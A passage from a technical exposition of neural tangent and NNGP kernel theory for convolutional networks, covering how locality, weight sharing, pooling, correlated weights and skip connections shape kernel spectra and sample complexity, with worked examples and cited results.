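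In the four-pixel example, the LCN kernel between x = (1,0|0,1) and the swapped input (0,1|1,0) is 0.32. The kernel of a flattened CNN approaches this value as the number of channels N grows. Its cross-position terms add a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1.2/√N, which is 0.12 with 100 channels and 0.01 with 10,000.

### Several layers

In deeper networks, the covariance tables of the CNN and the LCN differ only off the diagonal. Those entries are zero in an LCN, because the filter outputs at different positions come from separate weights, but are generally nonzero in a CNN. The diagonals agree in the first layer, where they contain only dot products of patches at the same position. Each layer's diagonal depends only on the diagonal of the layer below, so the diagonals agree in every layer, and a flattened readout uses only the diagonal.

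The NTK also depends on the gradients that flow back from the output. Let g(i) be the derivative of the output with respect to a channel's value at position i, before the nonlinearity, and let y(i) be an activation in the layer below. The filter weight for place r in the window acts at every position, so the derivative with respect to it is Σᵢ g(i) y(i + r). With primes for the same quantities at x′, this weight contributes

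Σᵢ Σⱼ g(i) g′(j) · y(i + r) y′(j + r)

to the kernel. In an LCN each position has its own weight and only the terms with i = j exist. In a CNN every pair of positions appears, but the average of g(i)g′(j) multiplies each one.

At the last hidden layer, this average is zero for i ≠ j because the readout weights at different positions are independent. One layer down, the gradient at position i is a sum of gradients from the positions i − r above, each multiplied by its own filter weight. Filter weights for different places in the window are independent, so the average for positions i and j contains only products from i − r and j − r, which are as far apart as i and j. Since the average is zero at the top for any two different positions, the cross-position terms are zero in every layer, and the CNN and the LCN have the same NTK.

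The LCN's extra filter weights, though numerous, therefore don't change the kernel. Weight sharing does affect how many channels a network needs to come close to its limit. When Novak and colleagues estimated NNGP kernels from random networks, the estimates converged more slowly with shared weights because they used fewer independent random numbers.

### What pooling restores

With global average pooling, the factor aₕᵢaₕⱼ becomes aₕ², which has mean one for every pair of positions. The cross-position terms therefore no longer cancel, and the kernel is the shift-invariant average of the whole table.

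Novak and colleagues also consider a readout that gives each position a fixed coefficient hᵢ before applying one output weight per channel. Its kernel is the sum of hᵢhⱼT(i, j) over all pairs of positions, where T is the final table. Pooling sets every hᵢ to 1/d. Weight sharing changes the kernel only if the same output weight acts at more than one position. Reading only the centre pixel sets one coefficient to 1 and the rest to 0, so the kernel is a single diagonal entry of T, and the CNN and LCN kernels coincide again.

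Pooling also needs weight sharing. Novak and colleagues find that pooling an LCN gives the same NNGP kernel as flattening it, up to a constant factor that makes no difference to ridgeless regression. This is exact for nonlinearities that average to zero, such as the error function (erf), an S-shaped curve. ReLU outputs have a positive average, so pooling an LCN adds one more term, the product of the average outputs at different positions. This term depends on the lengths of the patches but not on whether they look alike. In the four-pixel example it adds 0.16 to every kernel value. The NTK similarities of x and the swapped input, relative to x's own value, are then:

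| | Flattened readout | Global average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| LCN | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| CNN | 0.16 | 1 |

### Pooling as training on shifted copies

Practitioners often train a network on shifted copies of each image, with the same label, so that it learns to ignore position. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* that, for infinitely wide CNNs, pooling has exactly the same effect as adding every shifted copy to the training set of the flattened network.

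The proof uses two properties of the flattened kernel that hold when positions wrap around at the edges. Shifting both images by the same amount leaves the kernel unchanged, and averaging it over all d shifts of one image gives the pooled kernel.

Suppose that regression with the pooled kernel on n images gives image i the weight αᵢ. Now take the flattened kernel and a training set of all nd shifted copies, and give every copy of image i the weight αᵢ/d. The prediction at any input z is

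Σᵢ αᵢ · (1/d) Σₛ K_flat(z, xᵢ shifted by s) = Σᵢ αᵢ K_pool(z, xᵢ),

which is the pooled prediction. It fits the label of every original image, and since it is invariant to shifts, it fits the labels of all the copies as well. If the kernel matrix is invertible, only one set of weights fits all the labels, so this must be the set that regression on the copies finds. The two methods therefore agree at every test point.

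We can check this on the four-pixel inputs, using shifts of a whole patch. Trained on x alone, the LCN kernel predicts 0.58 for the changed input (1,0|1,0). If we add the swapped copy with the same label, each training example gets the weight 1/(2 + 0.318) and has a kernel value of 1.16 with the changed input, so the prediction rises to 1, the same as the pooled CNN's.

Pooling saves a lot of computation. With all its shifted copies, CIFAR-10 would have 51 million training images, and its kernel matrix would have a million times as many entries as the pooled kernel matrix. However, each entry of the pooled kernel takes about a thousand times as much computation.

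The proof requires circular padding. With zero padding, the equivalence and the invariance are only approximate, because a shift pushes some pixels out of the image and no other shift can bring them back. Li, Wang and colleagues used zero padding in their image experiments, so the theorem does not strictly apply to those experiments.

Wrapping an image around its edges also produces unrealistic pictures, such as an animal whose head and body are on opposite sides. Li, Wang and colleagues developed a kernel that averages only over shifts of up to c pixels in each direction. It corresponds to a CNN that averages each channel over windows of 2c + 1 pixels before a flattened readout. On CIFAR-10, the CNTK of a five-layer network classified 66.6% of test images correctly without pooling, 76.8% with global pooling and 80.1% with shifts of up to 12 pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small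 pictures of centred clothes, accuracy peaked with shifts of up to four pixels. These results fit the idea that pooling helps to the extent that shifting an image leaves its label plausible.

They also tested a common alternative explanation, that pooling prevents overfitting by reducing the number of output weights. They trained a ten-layer CNN of ordinary width with its last layer fixed at random values, so that those weights could not overfit. Pooling still improved accuracy.

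The theorem holds for any finite group of transformations that leaves the kernel unchanged when applied to both images, and the paper also applies it to mirror images. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) extends the link to networks that build other symmetries into their convolutions. At infinite width and at every point during training, the average prediction of such a network matches that of an ordinary network trained on all the transformed copies. According to *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021), this invariance reduces the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the size of the pooling window.

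### The test on CIFAR-10

Novak and colleagues compared trained networks with their NNGP kernels on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 images for training. The table gives test errors for the best model of each type. They selected these models from a range of depths, widths and initialisations, using separate images. Every trained network in the table classified all its training images correctly.

| Model | Trained network | NNGP kernel |
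|---|---|---|
| FCN | 45.5% | 41.1% |
| CNN, flattened, small learning rate | 33.3% | 32.9% |
| CNN, flattened, ReLU, large learning rate | 24.8% | 32.9% |
| CNN with global average pooling | 14.9% | 22.6% |

The flattened kernel appears twice because it does not depend on the learning rate. It is also the LCN's kernel, so the fall in error from 41.1% to 32.9% is due to locality alone. Pooling lowers the error by a further ten points, and at infinite width weight sharing contributes only through pooling.

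With a small learning rate, the flattened CNN did about as well as its kernel, as expected from the equivalence. With a large learning rate and ReLU units, its error was eight points lower. Networks with the erf nonlinearity gained nothing from a larger learning rate, and neither FCNs nor LCNs outperformed their kernels in this way. Novak and colleagues conjecture that finite CNNs benefit from equivariance, the property that shifting the input shifts the hidden activations. They add that more work is needed to separate the effects of finite width from those of the training method.

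A second comparison included LCNs and used a fixed architecture of eight layers with ReLU units. The FCN and its kernel had the lowest accuracy. The LCN, the LCN with pooling and the flattened CNN's kernel did better, with similar accuracy to one another. The trained flattened CNN did considerably better again, and the CNN with pooling did best. The LCN had only 32 channels against the CNN's 1,024, but more channels would probably have improved its accuracy little, because it already matched its infinite-width kernel. A more serious problem is that Novak and colleagues chose the settings because they suited trained CNNs, which may exaggerate the CNN's advantage over the kernels.

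The most direct check of the theory used small networks with three hidden layers and the erf nonlinearity, trained on 500 images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. As the number of channels grew from 1 to 4,096, the accuracy of CNNs and LCNs, with and without pooling, approached that of the corresponding kernels. This task needs far less computation than full CIFAR-10 but is much less like practical image recognition.

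The eight-point gap between the pooled CNN and its kernel is harder to interpret. Novak and colleagues selected the CNN from many candidates but evaluated only one pooled kernel, which they added after publication. Other depths or initial variances might have narrowed the gap. Some of it could also come from training the lower layers, which the NNGP kernel does not account for. Later work compares finite networks with the NTK.

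### Correlated weights

The cross-position terms cancel whenever the initial weights are independent and have mean zero, even if they are not Gaussian. *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026) proves that wide CNNs still converge to Gaussian processes when the weights are drawn independently from non-Gaussian distributions with mean zero and enough finite moments.

Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk (2021), in *Correlated weights in infinite limits of deep convolutional neural networks*, argue that the loss of weight sharing comes from assuming independent weights, not from infinite width. If the output weights at positions i and j have covariance S(i, j), the NNGP kernel becomes the sum of S(i, j)T(i, j) over all pairs of positions. Independent weights leave only the diagonal terms, which give the LCN kernel, while perfectly correlated weights give global average pooling.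 Intermediate correlations give a kernel that tolerates small shifts better than large ones.

In the four-pixel example, let ρ be the correlation between a channel's two output weights. The NNGP similarity of x and the swapped input, divided by x's similarity with itself, is (0.32 + ρ)/(1 + 0.32ρ). It rises from 0.32 for independent weights to 0.71 at ρ = 0.5 and 1 at ρ = 1.

Correlations within the filters of a deep network have a similar effect, even with a flattened readout. When the weights for places r and r′ in a window are correlated, the covariance at position i also includes the product of activations at two different positions, i + r and i + r′. Off-diagonal entries therefore affect the diagonal of the next layer, and the CNN and LCN kernels differ. The recursion then needs the whole table, as it does with pooling.

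Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk tested this on subsets of CIFAR-10 with up to 10,240 images, using the NNGP kernels of two architectures. They made the correlation between output weights fall with distance and varied the length scale over which it fell. Intermediate correlation gave a modest improvement over pooling, mainly for a 14-layer network without earlier pooling, and the gain grew with the number of images. The best length scale for both architectures was about 17 positions, and weights that far apart have a correlation of 0.48. But the second architecture pools in earlier layers and ends with a grid of only 8 × 8 positions. At that length scale, the correlations between its output weights are all above 0.7, so its best kernel is close to ordinary pooling.

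They also replaced the pooling steps inside the second network with larger filters whose weights were correlated. This matched the accuracy of the original design, whereas the same filters with independent weights did clearly worse.

Trained networks do develop such correlations. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) found strong correlations between weights in the same 3 × 3 filter of a 20-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, but none between channels. This supports using correlated weights in a Bayesian prior, which describes plausible weights before any data is seen. It is weaker evidence about the NTK, which depends on the initial weights, because standard initialisation draws them independently.

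## Spectral theorems: eigenfunctions and eigenvalues with and without convolution

A kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues depend on both the architecture and the distribution of the inputs. They have no known closed form for photographs, so the theorems assume simpler inputs, such as independent random signs or points spread evenly over spheres. On these inputs, an FCN's kernel is so symmetric that large families of functions must share one eigenvalue. The locality of convolution breaks most of this symmetry, so functions of nearby pixels can have larger eigenvalues than functions of distant ones.

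### Fully connected networks

On the unit sphere in d dimensions, the FCN's kernel is a function κ of the dot product x·x′. If the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, all spherical harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue, because rotating an eigenfunction gives another with the same eigenvalue. For instance, a rotation can turn x₁x₂ into x₁x₇₀₀, so the two have the same eigenvalue even if pixels 1 and 2 are neighbours and pixel 700 is on the far side of the image.

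The eigenvalue μₖ for degree k is proportional to

∫ κ(t) Pₖ(t) (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) dt,

where t runs from −1 to 1 and Pₖ is the Legendre polynomial of degree k in d dimensions.

Adding layers to the FCN changes κ, but it hardly changes how fast μₖ falls as k grows. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, proved that the rate depends on how smooth κ is at t = 1 and t = −1, where the two inputs are identical or opposite. If κ(1 − s) equals a polynomial in s plus a term proportional to s^ν, with ν not a whole number, and κ behaves similarly at the other end, then μₖ falls as k^(−(d+2ν−1)). For the two ReLU functions from which the kernels are built, the expansions are

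κ₀(1 − s) = 1 − (√2/π) s^(1/2) + … and κ₁(1 − s) = 1 − s + (2√2/3π) s^(3/2) + …

The NTK contains κ₀, so ν = 1/2 and its eigenvalues fall as k^(−d). The NNGP kernel contains only κ₁, so ν = 3/2 and its eigenvalues fall as k^(−(d+2)).

Each added layer applies κ₁ to the NNGP kernel of the layer below. Substituting the second expansion into itself gives 1 − s + 2(2√2/3π) s^(3/2) + …, which doubles the coefficient of s^(3/2) but does not change the exponent. Further layers raise the coefficient in the same way. The NTK behaves similarly, and for each kernel the eigenvalues decay at the same rate at every depth from three layers up.

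The two-layer NTK is a partial exception because, without bias weights, its eigenvalues are zero at every odd degree from three upwards. Adding bias weights or a third layer makes these eigenvalues nonzero.

The theorem is specific to the ReLU. With a step function as the nonlinearity, the NNGP eigenvalues fall more slowly with each added layer.

Bietti and Bach also ran kernel regression on 50,000 MNIST images. The NTKs of FCNs with two to five layers reached test accuracies between 98.46% and 98.53%. The Laplace kernel, the exponential of minus the distance between two inputs, is not derived from a network, but its eigenvalues decay at the same rate, and it reached 98.39%. So a deep ReLU FCN has little advantage over a shallow one in the kernel regime.

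These rates describe very high degrees in a fixed number of dimensions. With thousands of pixels, regression on any realistic training set can learn only the lowest degrees, and the number of eigenfunctions at each degree matters more than the rates. A kernel's eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x). If this average is 1 and 4.7 million quadratic functions share one eigenvalue, that eigenvalue is at most 1 in 4.7 million. To give some quadratic functions a larger eigenvalue than this, a kernel has to give others a smaller one.

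### One convolutional layer

An LCN with one hidden layer does this by dropping every function that combines two patches. Suppose the patches do not overlap and are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose also that the constant function is an eigenfunction of the patch kernel, as it is for random signs and for points spread evenly over a sphere. The patch kernel then has the expansion

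Θ(u, v) = λ₀ + Σⱼ λⱼ φⱼ(u) φⱼ(v),

where every φⱼ has mean zero. The LCN kernel is the average of the patch kernel over the m positions. Substituting the expansion gives

K_LCN(x, x′) = λ₀ + Σⱼ Σᵢ (λⱼ/m) φⱼ(x⁽ⁱ⁾) φⱼ(x′⁽ⁱ⁾).

Multiplying the LCN kernel by φⱼ(x′⁽ⁱ⁾) and averaging over x′ gives (λⱼ/m) φⱼ(x⁽ⁱ⁾), so φⱼ(x⁽ⁱ⁾) is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λⱼ/m. The terms from other positions vanish because the patches are independent and φⱼ has mean zero. Each of these eigenfunctions depends on a single patch, and each eigenvalue λⱼ/m occurs m times, once for each position.

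For the pooled CNN, the average runs over all pairs of positions, and the double sum factorises:

K_CNN(x, x′) = λ₀ + Σⱼ (λⱼ/m) Φⱼ(x) Φⱼ(x′), with Φⱼ(x) = m^(−1/2) Σᵢ φⱼ(x⁽ⁱ⁾).

Pooling replaces the m copies of φⱼ with their sum, which keeps the eigenvalue λⱼ/m. All other combinations of the copies, such as the difference between φⱼ on the first patch and on the second, have eigenvalue zero. Favero and colleagues prove both decompositions and extend them to overlapping patches, assuming that the kernel depends only on the difference between two patches and that inputs are uniformly distributed on a torus.

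The four-pixel inputs AA, AB, BA and BB from the earlier examples make this concrete. Let φ be 1 for patch A and −1 for patch B, and let all four inputs be equally likely. The NTK eigenvalues are:

| Eigenfunction | FCN | LCN | Pooled CNN | Two-layer CNN, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.10 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.70 |
| φ(first) + φ(second) | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| φ(first) − φ(second) | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.58 |
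| φ(first) × φ(second) | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

The zero eigenvalues explain the failures on the earlier tasks. The pooled CNN's kernel has eigenvalue zero on the difference, so it cannot learn whether the first patch is A. Both one-layer convolutional kernels have eigenvalue zero on the product, so neither can learn whether the patches match.

Larger inputs show how much locality and pooling shrink the list of patterns. Let each input consist of d = 32 independent random signs, cut into m = 4 patches of q = 8. An FCN's kernel depends only on how many signs two inputs have in common. Its eigenfunctions are the products of distinct variables, and all products of the same number of variables share an eigenvalue. For the LCN, all the variables in a product must come from one patch. The pooled CNN has one eigenfunction for each set of positions within a patch, the sum of the corresponding products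 over the four patches. With bias weights included, so that degree three is not missing, the counts are:

| Variables multiplied | FCN | LCN | Pooled CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| 2 | 496 | 112 | 28 |
| 3 | 4,960 | 224 | 56 |
| 4 | 35,960 | 280 | 70 |

Pooling divides every count by four, the number of patches. Locality reduces the counts by a factor that grows with the degree, from 4 for pairs to 22 for triples and 128 for products of four. It does this by excluding every product that spans more than one patch, including 384 of the 496 pairs.

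In practice, patches usually overlap. Suppose there is a patch at each of the 32 positions, wrapping around at the ends. Products of different variables are still uncorrelated, so they remain eigenfunctions of the LCN kernel. The kernel averages 32 patch kernels, and a product gets a contribution from each patch that contains all its variables. Two neighbouring variables share seven patches, two variables seven places apart share one, and variables further apart share none. The eigenvalue of a pair therefore falls linearly with distance and reaches zero at distance eight, so even a single convolutional layer favours products of nearby pixels over products of distant ones.

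### Deep networks: how many pixels vary

Stacking convolutional layers brings back functions that combine distant pixels. Geifman and colleagues analysed this effect for ReLU networks at a fixed image size. Each of their inputs is a row of d pixels with ζ channels per pixel (three for a colour image), scaled so that every pixel's channel vector has length one. The inputs are uniformly distributed over all such rows. The network's first layer processes each pixel separately, and is followed by convolutional layers with filters of q pixels.

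With a flattened readout, the kernel depends on two images only through d dot products, one for each pixel. It is therefore unchanged if we apply the same rotation to a single pixel's channel vectors in both images. Each eigenfunction is a product of spherical harmonics, one for each pixel, with frequencies (k₁, …, k_d). A frequency of zero means the function does not depend on that pixel. With two channels, a pixel is a point on a circle, and its harmonics are sines and cosines of kᵢ times the angle. The pooled kernel's eigenfunctions are sums of these products over all shifts of the image, as in the one-layer case.

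For the NTK of a network that reads out a single position, the eigenvalues satisfy

c₁ ∏ A^(min(pᵢ, kᵢ)) kᵢ^(−(ζ+2)) ≤ λ ≤ c₂ ∏ kᵢ^(−(ζ−1+1/d)).

The products run over the pixels with kᵢ above zero, and the function must depend only on pixels that can affect the output. The constants c₁, c₂ and A depend on the depth, and A is greater than one. The flattened and pooled kernels have the same eigenvalues, which are averages of the earlier eigenvalues over all shifts of the frequency list.

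The eigenvalue shrinks by a separate factor for each pixel in which the eigenfunction has a high frequency. An eigenfunction that varies rapidly with one pixel therefore has a much larger eigenvalue than one that varies equally rapidly with four. The filter size does not affect the exponents, and the image size affects them only through the small term 1/d. For an FCN, the exponent grows with the total number of inputs, even if the function depends on only a few of them.

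The remaining factor, A^(min(pᵢ, kᵢ)), depends on the number pᵢ of paths through the network from pixel i to the output. With three-pixel filters, one convolutional layer gives three pixels one path each. Two layers give five pixels 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths, and three layers give seven pixels 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. With more layers, the counts approach a bell curve, and pixels near the centre have by far the most paths.

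After averaging over shifts, only the distance between pixels matters, not their position in the image. In the three-layer case, two adjacent pixels can both be near the centre of an output's receptive field, with 7 and 6 paths to that output. Two pixels six places apart can affect the same output only from opposite ends of its receptive field, with one path each. Geifman and colleagues calculated this factor for several architectures whose outputs each depend on 61 pixels. It fell exponentially with the distance between the two pixels, and faster for many layers of small filters than for a few layers of large ones.

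The path factor appears only in the lower bound, so the theorem allows a preference for nearby pixels but does not prove one. The evidence for it is numerical. For a four-pixel input, the eigenvalues were larger when two pixels with high frequencies were adjacent than when a constant pixel separated them. The two sets of eigenvalues fell at similar rates and differed by a roughly constant factor. In a deep network with circular padding whose outputs depend on the whole image, all pixels have nearly the same number of paths, so the preference should fade. Real CNNs mostly use zero padding, which preserves the preference.

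Geifman and colleagues also measured how fast the eigenvalues of the NNGP kernel fall for a three-layer network with q = 2 and four pixels. They gave one, two, three or four pixels the same frequency k and fitted the slope of the eigenvalue against k on logarithmic axes. The setups differ in the number of channels, which itself affects the slope:

| Pixels with frequency k | CNN, 3 channels | CNN without the one-pixel first layer, 2 channels | FCN, 2 channels |
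|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.6 | −7.3 | −12.4 |
| 2 | −7.7 | −7.5 | −11.8 |
| 3 | −9.3 | −9.2 | −11.6 |
| 4 | −11.5 | −11.7 | −11.7 |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison because they have the same number of channels. When the frequency in one pixel doubles, the eigenvalue falls by a factor of about 160 for the CNN and about 5,400 for the FCN. When all four pixels vary, the eigenvalues of the two kernels fall equally fast. The CNN therefore has an advantage only for functions whose rapid variation comes from a few pixels.

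By the theorem, each varying pixel should add between 2.75 and 5 to the size of the slope for the NNGP kernel of the three-channel CNN with four pixels. The one-pixel slope of −5.6 is slightly steeper than this range, probably because the bounds describe the limit of high frequencies. The four-pixel slope of −11.5 is near the shallow end of its range of −11 to −20.

To test whether the spectrum describes networks of ordinary size, Geifman and colleagues trained CNNs with 1,000 channels to fit individual eigenfunctions, on inputs of eight pixels with two channels each. If training follows the kernel, the number of steps should be inversely proportional to the eigenvalue. They counted the steps needed to reduce the error to 10⁻⁴ and plotted them against the product of the frequencies on logarithmic axes. The slope was 1.3, inside the predicted range of 1.125 to 4. This is a weak test, because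 the range is so wide that doubling a frequency could multiply the training time by anything from 2.2 to 16. A more specific test compared pixel positions, and the networks learnt functions of two adjacent pixels faster than functions of two pixels with a third between them, as expected from the path factor.

### Degree and distance together

The bounds for deep ReLU networks leave a wide gap because they cover arbitrarily high frequencies. In *Eigenspace Restructuring*, Lechao Xiao closes the gap by keeping the degree of the function fixed as the number of input variables, d, grows. The patch and filter sizes grow as fixed powers of d. Each patch is distributed uniformly on its own sphere, and the filters do not overlap, so the network's connections form a tree.

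For example, when d = 256, the first layer takes 64 patches of four variables as input. Each of the next three layers combines groups of four neighbouring units, leaving 16 units, then 4, then 1. A final nonlinearity follows the last layer. We can estimate the size of an eigenvalue, ignoring constants, by following its eigenfunction up this tree.

- **Two variables in one patch.** The patch has about 4² quadratic functions, which share one eigenvalue of the patch kernel, so each gets about 1/16. On the way to the output, the patch's contribution passes through three averages over four units, each of which multiplies it by 1/4. The result is 1/16 × 1/64 = 1/1,024.
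- **Two variables in neighbouring patches of the same group.** Each variable brings a factor of 1/4 from its own patch. The two contributions also pass through the first average separately, at another 1/4 each, before they meet. Two shared averages follow, giving 1/4,096.
- **Two variables whose patches meet only at the top.** Each contribution passes through all three averages alone, which gives (1/4 × 1/64)² = 1/65,536.

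An FCN gives all three kinds of pair an eigenvalue of about 1/256² = 1/65,536. The deep CNN's eigenvalue is therefore no smaller than the FCN's for distant pairs, and 64 times larger for pairs within a patch.

Xiao writes each eigenvalue as d^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the learning index, the sum of two parts. The frequency index is the degree of the function multiplied by the exponent of the patch size. The spatial index is the length of the shortest tree that connects the patches involved to the output, where each branch counts according to the size of the average it passes through. The indices for d = 256 are:

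| Function | FCN | CNN, patches of 16, two layers | CNN, patches of 4, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree 2 within one patch of 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Degree 2 across patches that meet at the top | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Degree 5 within one patch of 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the four-layer CNN, a function of degree five in four neighbouring variables has the same index as a product of two variables at opposite ends of the input. A CNN with one convolutional layer and a linear readout also gives large eigenvalues to high-degree functions of a single patch, but none to functions that combine patches.

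The accompanying theorem on generalisation covers the NNGP kernel and the NTK with a flattened readout. Suppose there are about d^r training examples and r is not itself an index. As d grows, ridgeless regression learns the eigenfunctions with indices below r and none of those above it, so its test error approaches the target's power in the eigenfunctions above r. This agrees with the rule that n examples are enough to learn about n eigenfunctions, because about d^ℓ eigenfunctions have index ℓ. Unlike the general formula behind that rule, the theorem is proven, though only for these inputs. With unlimited data, training for a time of about d^r likewise learns the functions with indices below r.

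Global average pooling reduces the number of examples needed but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so it does not make training faster once there is plenty of data.

Xiao tested these predictions on inputs of 256 variables with up to 327,680 examples (r ≈ 2.28). The target was a sum of eight eigenfunctions of equal power, with different degrees and distances. Xiao used both kernel regression and networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, with 2,048 units per layer in the FCN and 512 channels in the CNNs. The FCN learnt the functions of degree one and two but not those of degree three or more. The CNN with patches of 16 also partly learnt two higher-degree functions with short range. The four-layer CNN learnt the functions roughly in the order of their indices and was the only architecture to make progress on the function of degree five.

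One result did not fit. In the four-layer CNN, the degree-five function and the long-range function of degree two both have index 2. Kernel regression learnt the long-range function faster, but the trained network learnt it more slowly than both the degree-five function and a function with index 2.25. Xiao suspects that stochastic gradient descent has an effect the kernel does not capture.

The experiments agreed better with the prediction about pooling. With 327,680 examples, trained CNNs with and without pooling learnt the first six of seven shift-invariant functions at almost the same speed. Pooling helped only with the seventh, which has an index of 2.5. With four times as many examples, that difference also disappeared.

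ResNet50, a standard 50-layer CNN, showed a similar pattern on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs. With an eighth of the training images, the pooled network classified 57.7% of the validation images correctly and the flattened version 38.4%. With all the training images, they classified 76.5% and 74.5% correctly. These results are consistent with the theorem but do not test it directly, because such networks are far from the kernel limit.

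The theorem has two restrictions that matter for image networks. First, it requires hidden nonlinearities with a zero average and a nonzero contribution at every degree, which excludes the ReLU. Xiao's experiments used a nonlinearity chosen to meet these conditions more closely. Second, the filters do not overlap, so distance in the tree can differ greatly from distance in the image. In the example with 256 variables, the 128th and 129th are neighbours, but their branches meet only at the top, so their product has index 2, as if they were at opposite ends. Overlapping filters, as in the analysis by Geifman and colleagues, avoid these boundaries between branches.

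### Skip connections

Many modern CNNs, including ResNet50, have skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks* (Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues, 2022) derives how these connections affect the spectrum, using the same normalised pixels and ReLU units as the earlier analysis of deep networks.

With skip connections, the eigenfunctions are the same products of harmonics and the bounds have the same exponents. The measured slopes also hardly change. For a three-layer NNGP kernel with four pixels and a readout from one position, the slopes for one to four varying pixels were −5.25, −6.8, −8.5 and −9.8 without skip connections, and −5.3, −6.84, −8.77 and −9.85 with them.

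Skip connections change the constant factor in the lower bound, replacing the path counts of the full L-layer network with a weighted sum of the corresponding terms for networks of every depth from 1 to L. Because signals can bypass layers, the kernel behaves like a mixture of shallow and deep CNNs. The shallow ones have small receptive fields and add weight to functions of a few neighbouring pixels, so skip connections should make the kernel more local.

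As with the original path factor, this follows from a lower bound. Barzilai and colleagues supported it by measuring how strongly each pixel affects the output in eight-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in the corresponding kernels. In both the networks and the kernels, skip connections concentrated the effect near the centre of the visible region.

Skip connections may also speed up training. The speed of gradient descent along its slowest direction depends on the condition number of the kernel matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. For NNGP kernels with a flattened readout, Barzilai and colleagues replaced each matrix with a simpler one that has one value on the diagonal and one average value everywhere else. They proved that beyond some depth, the condition number of this simpler matrix is smaller with skip connections than without, though in both cases it grows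 without limit as layers are added. Condition numbers of the original matrices, computed for 100 inputs, were also smaller with skip connections and were close to the lower bounds from the simpler matrices.

The benefits depend on how the network scales its layers. Earlier work on fully connected networks proposed multiplying each layer's contribution by a factor that shrinks with depth, to keep very deep kernels stable. In a convolutional network with a single-position readout, if this factor is L^(−γ) with 0.5 < γ ≤ 1, the normalised kernel converges, as the depth L grows, to the dot product of one pixel in the two images. The limiting kernel can learn only linear functions of that pixel, so Barzilai and colleagues recommend the usual factor of 1.

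### Correlated pixels and loose bounds

All the convolutional results above assume independent patches or pixels, but neighbouring parts of a photograph usually look alike. In the two-patch example, if φ(first) and φ(second) have correlation ρ, and A and B remain equally likely at each position, the kernel does not change. Its eigenvalues do, because they are averages over inputs. In the LCN, the eigenvalue of the sum becomes 0.42(1 + ρ) and that of the difference 0.42(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 these are 0.80 and 0.04.

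The pooled CNN has the same eigenvalue for the sum, 0.80, and an eigenvalue of zero for the difference. Strong correlation therefore brings the LCN's spectrum close to the pooled CNN's, even though the LCN does not share weights. Counting m separate copies of each pattern overstates the difference between the two kernels on such inputs.

Scaling every pixel to length one is another idealisation, since it removes differences in brightness between pixels of the same colour. Xiao suggests relaxing the assumptions by confining each patch to a low-dimensional curved surface or by letting nearby patches depend on one another. With either change, the products of harmonics would generally no longer be exact eigenfunctions.

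The bounds for deep ReLU networks are loose even on idealised inputs. With two channels and eight pixels, as in the training test, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 750 when the product of the frequencies is 10, ignoring the unknown constants. A pattern that varies with two pixels could therefore have a larger or smaller eigenvalue than a one-pixel pattern of higher frequency without contradicting the theorem. The bounds are most useful for comparing functions whose frequencies or numbers of varying pixels differ greatly.

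## Sample-size theorems: how many examples each kernel needs

If a kernel learns roughly n eigenfunctions from n examples, it needs roughly as many examples as there are eigenfunctions to learn before it reaches the target. This is a theorem for idealised inputs. *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) proved it for shift-invariant kernels, and *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (Misiakiewicz and Mei, 2021) proved it for kernels with small patches, with and without pooling.

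The theorems treat images as rows of d pixels that wrap around at the ends. In the work on small patches, each pixel is +1 or −1 at random, and a patch of q neighbouring pixels starts at every position. To compare the kernels fairly, we need a target that all of them can represent, such as the sum of xᵢxᵢ₊₁xᵢ₊₂ over all positions i. This polynomial has degree ℓ = 3 and is local, because each term fits inside a patch. Shifting the image does not change its value.

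The table shows how the number of examples needed grows for targets of this kind. The last two columns use d = 1,024 (the number of pixels in a 32 × 32 image), q = 9 and ℓ = 3.

| Kernel | Examples needed, up to constants | Scaling in the example | Patterns of degree 3 in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | d^ℓ | 1.07 billion | 178 million |
| FCN kernel averaged over all shifts | d^(ℓ−1) | 1.05 million | 174,251 |
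| LCN | d·q^(ℓ−1) | 82,944 | 28,672 |
| CNN with global average pooling | q^(ℓ−1) | 81 | 28 |

The kernel in the second row belongs to a pooled CNN whose filters cover the whole image, so it has shift invariance without locality. A CNN with a flattened readout has the same kernel as the LCN.

These figures are scalings without constants, not forecasts. The last column counts the patterns exactly and is three to six times smaller than the column beside it. The figure of 81 deserves particular caution, because the theorems for local kernels let the patch size q grow as a power of d, and here q is only 9. The pooled kernel then has only 256 patterns besides the constant function. Degrees one to nine have 1, 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8 and 1 of them, so no degree has many more patterns than the one before, although the theory assumes that each does. It is safer to conclude from the table that the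 pooled CNN needs tens or hundreds of examples for a task on which the FCN needs hundreds of millions.

Misiakiewicz and Mei tested the scalings with d = 30 and q = 10. For the cubic target above, the scalings predict 100 examples for the pooled CNN, 3,000 for the LCN and 27,000 for the FCN, and the measured errors vanished around those sizes. For a product of four neighbouring pixels, the kernels needed far fewer examples than predicted, which they attribute to the small patch. Exact counts would explain part of the gap, since the pooled kernel has 84 patterns of degree four rather than the scaling's 1,000, and the FCN has 27,405 rather than 810,000.

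### Why a kernel learns a whole block at once

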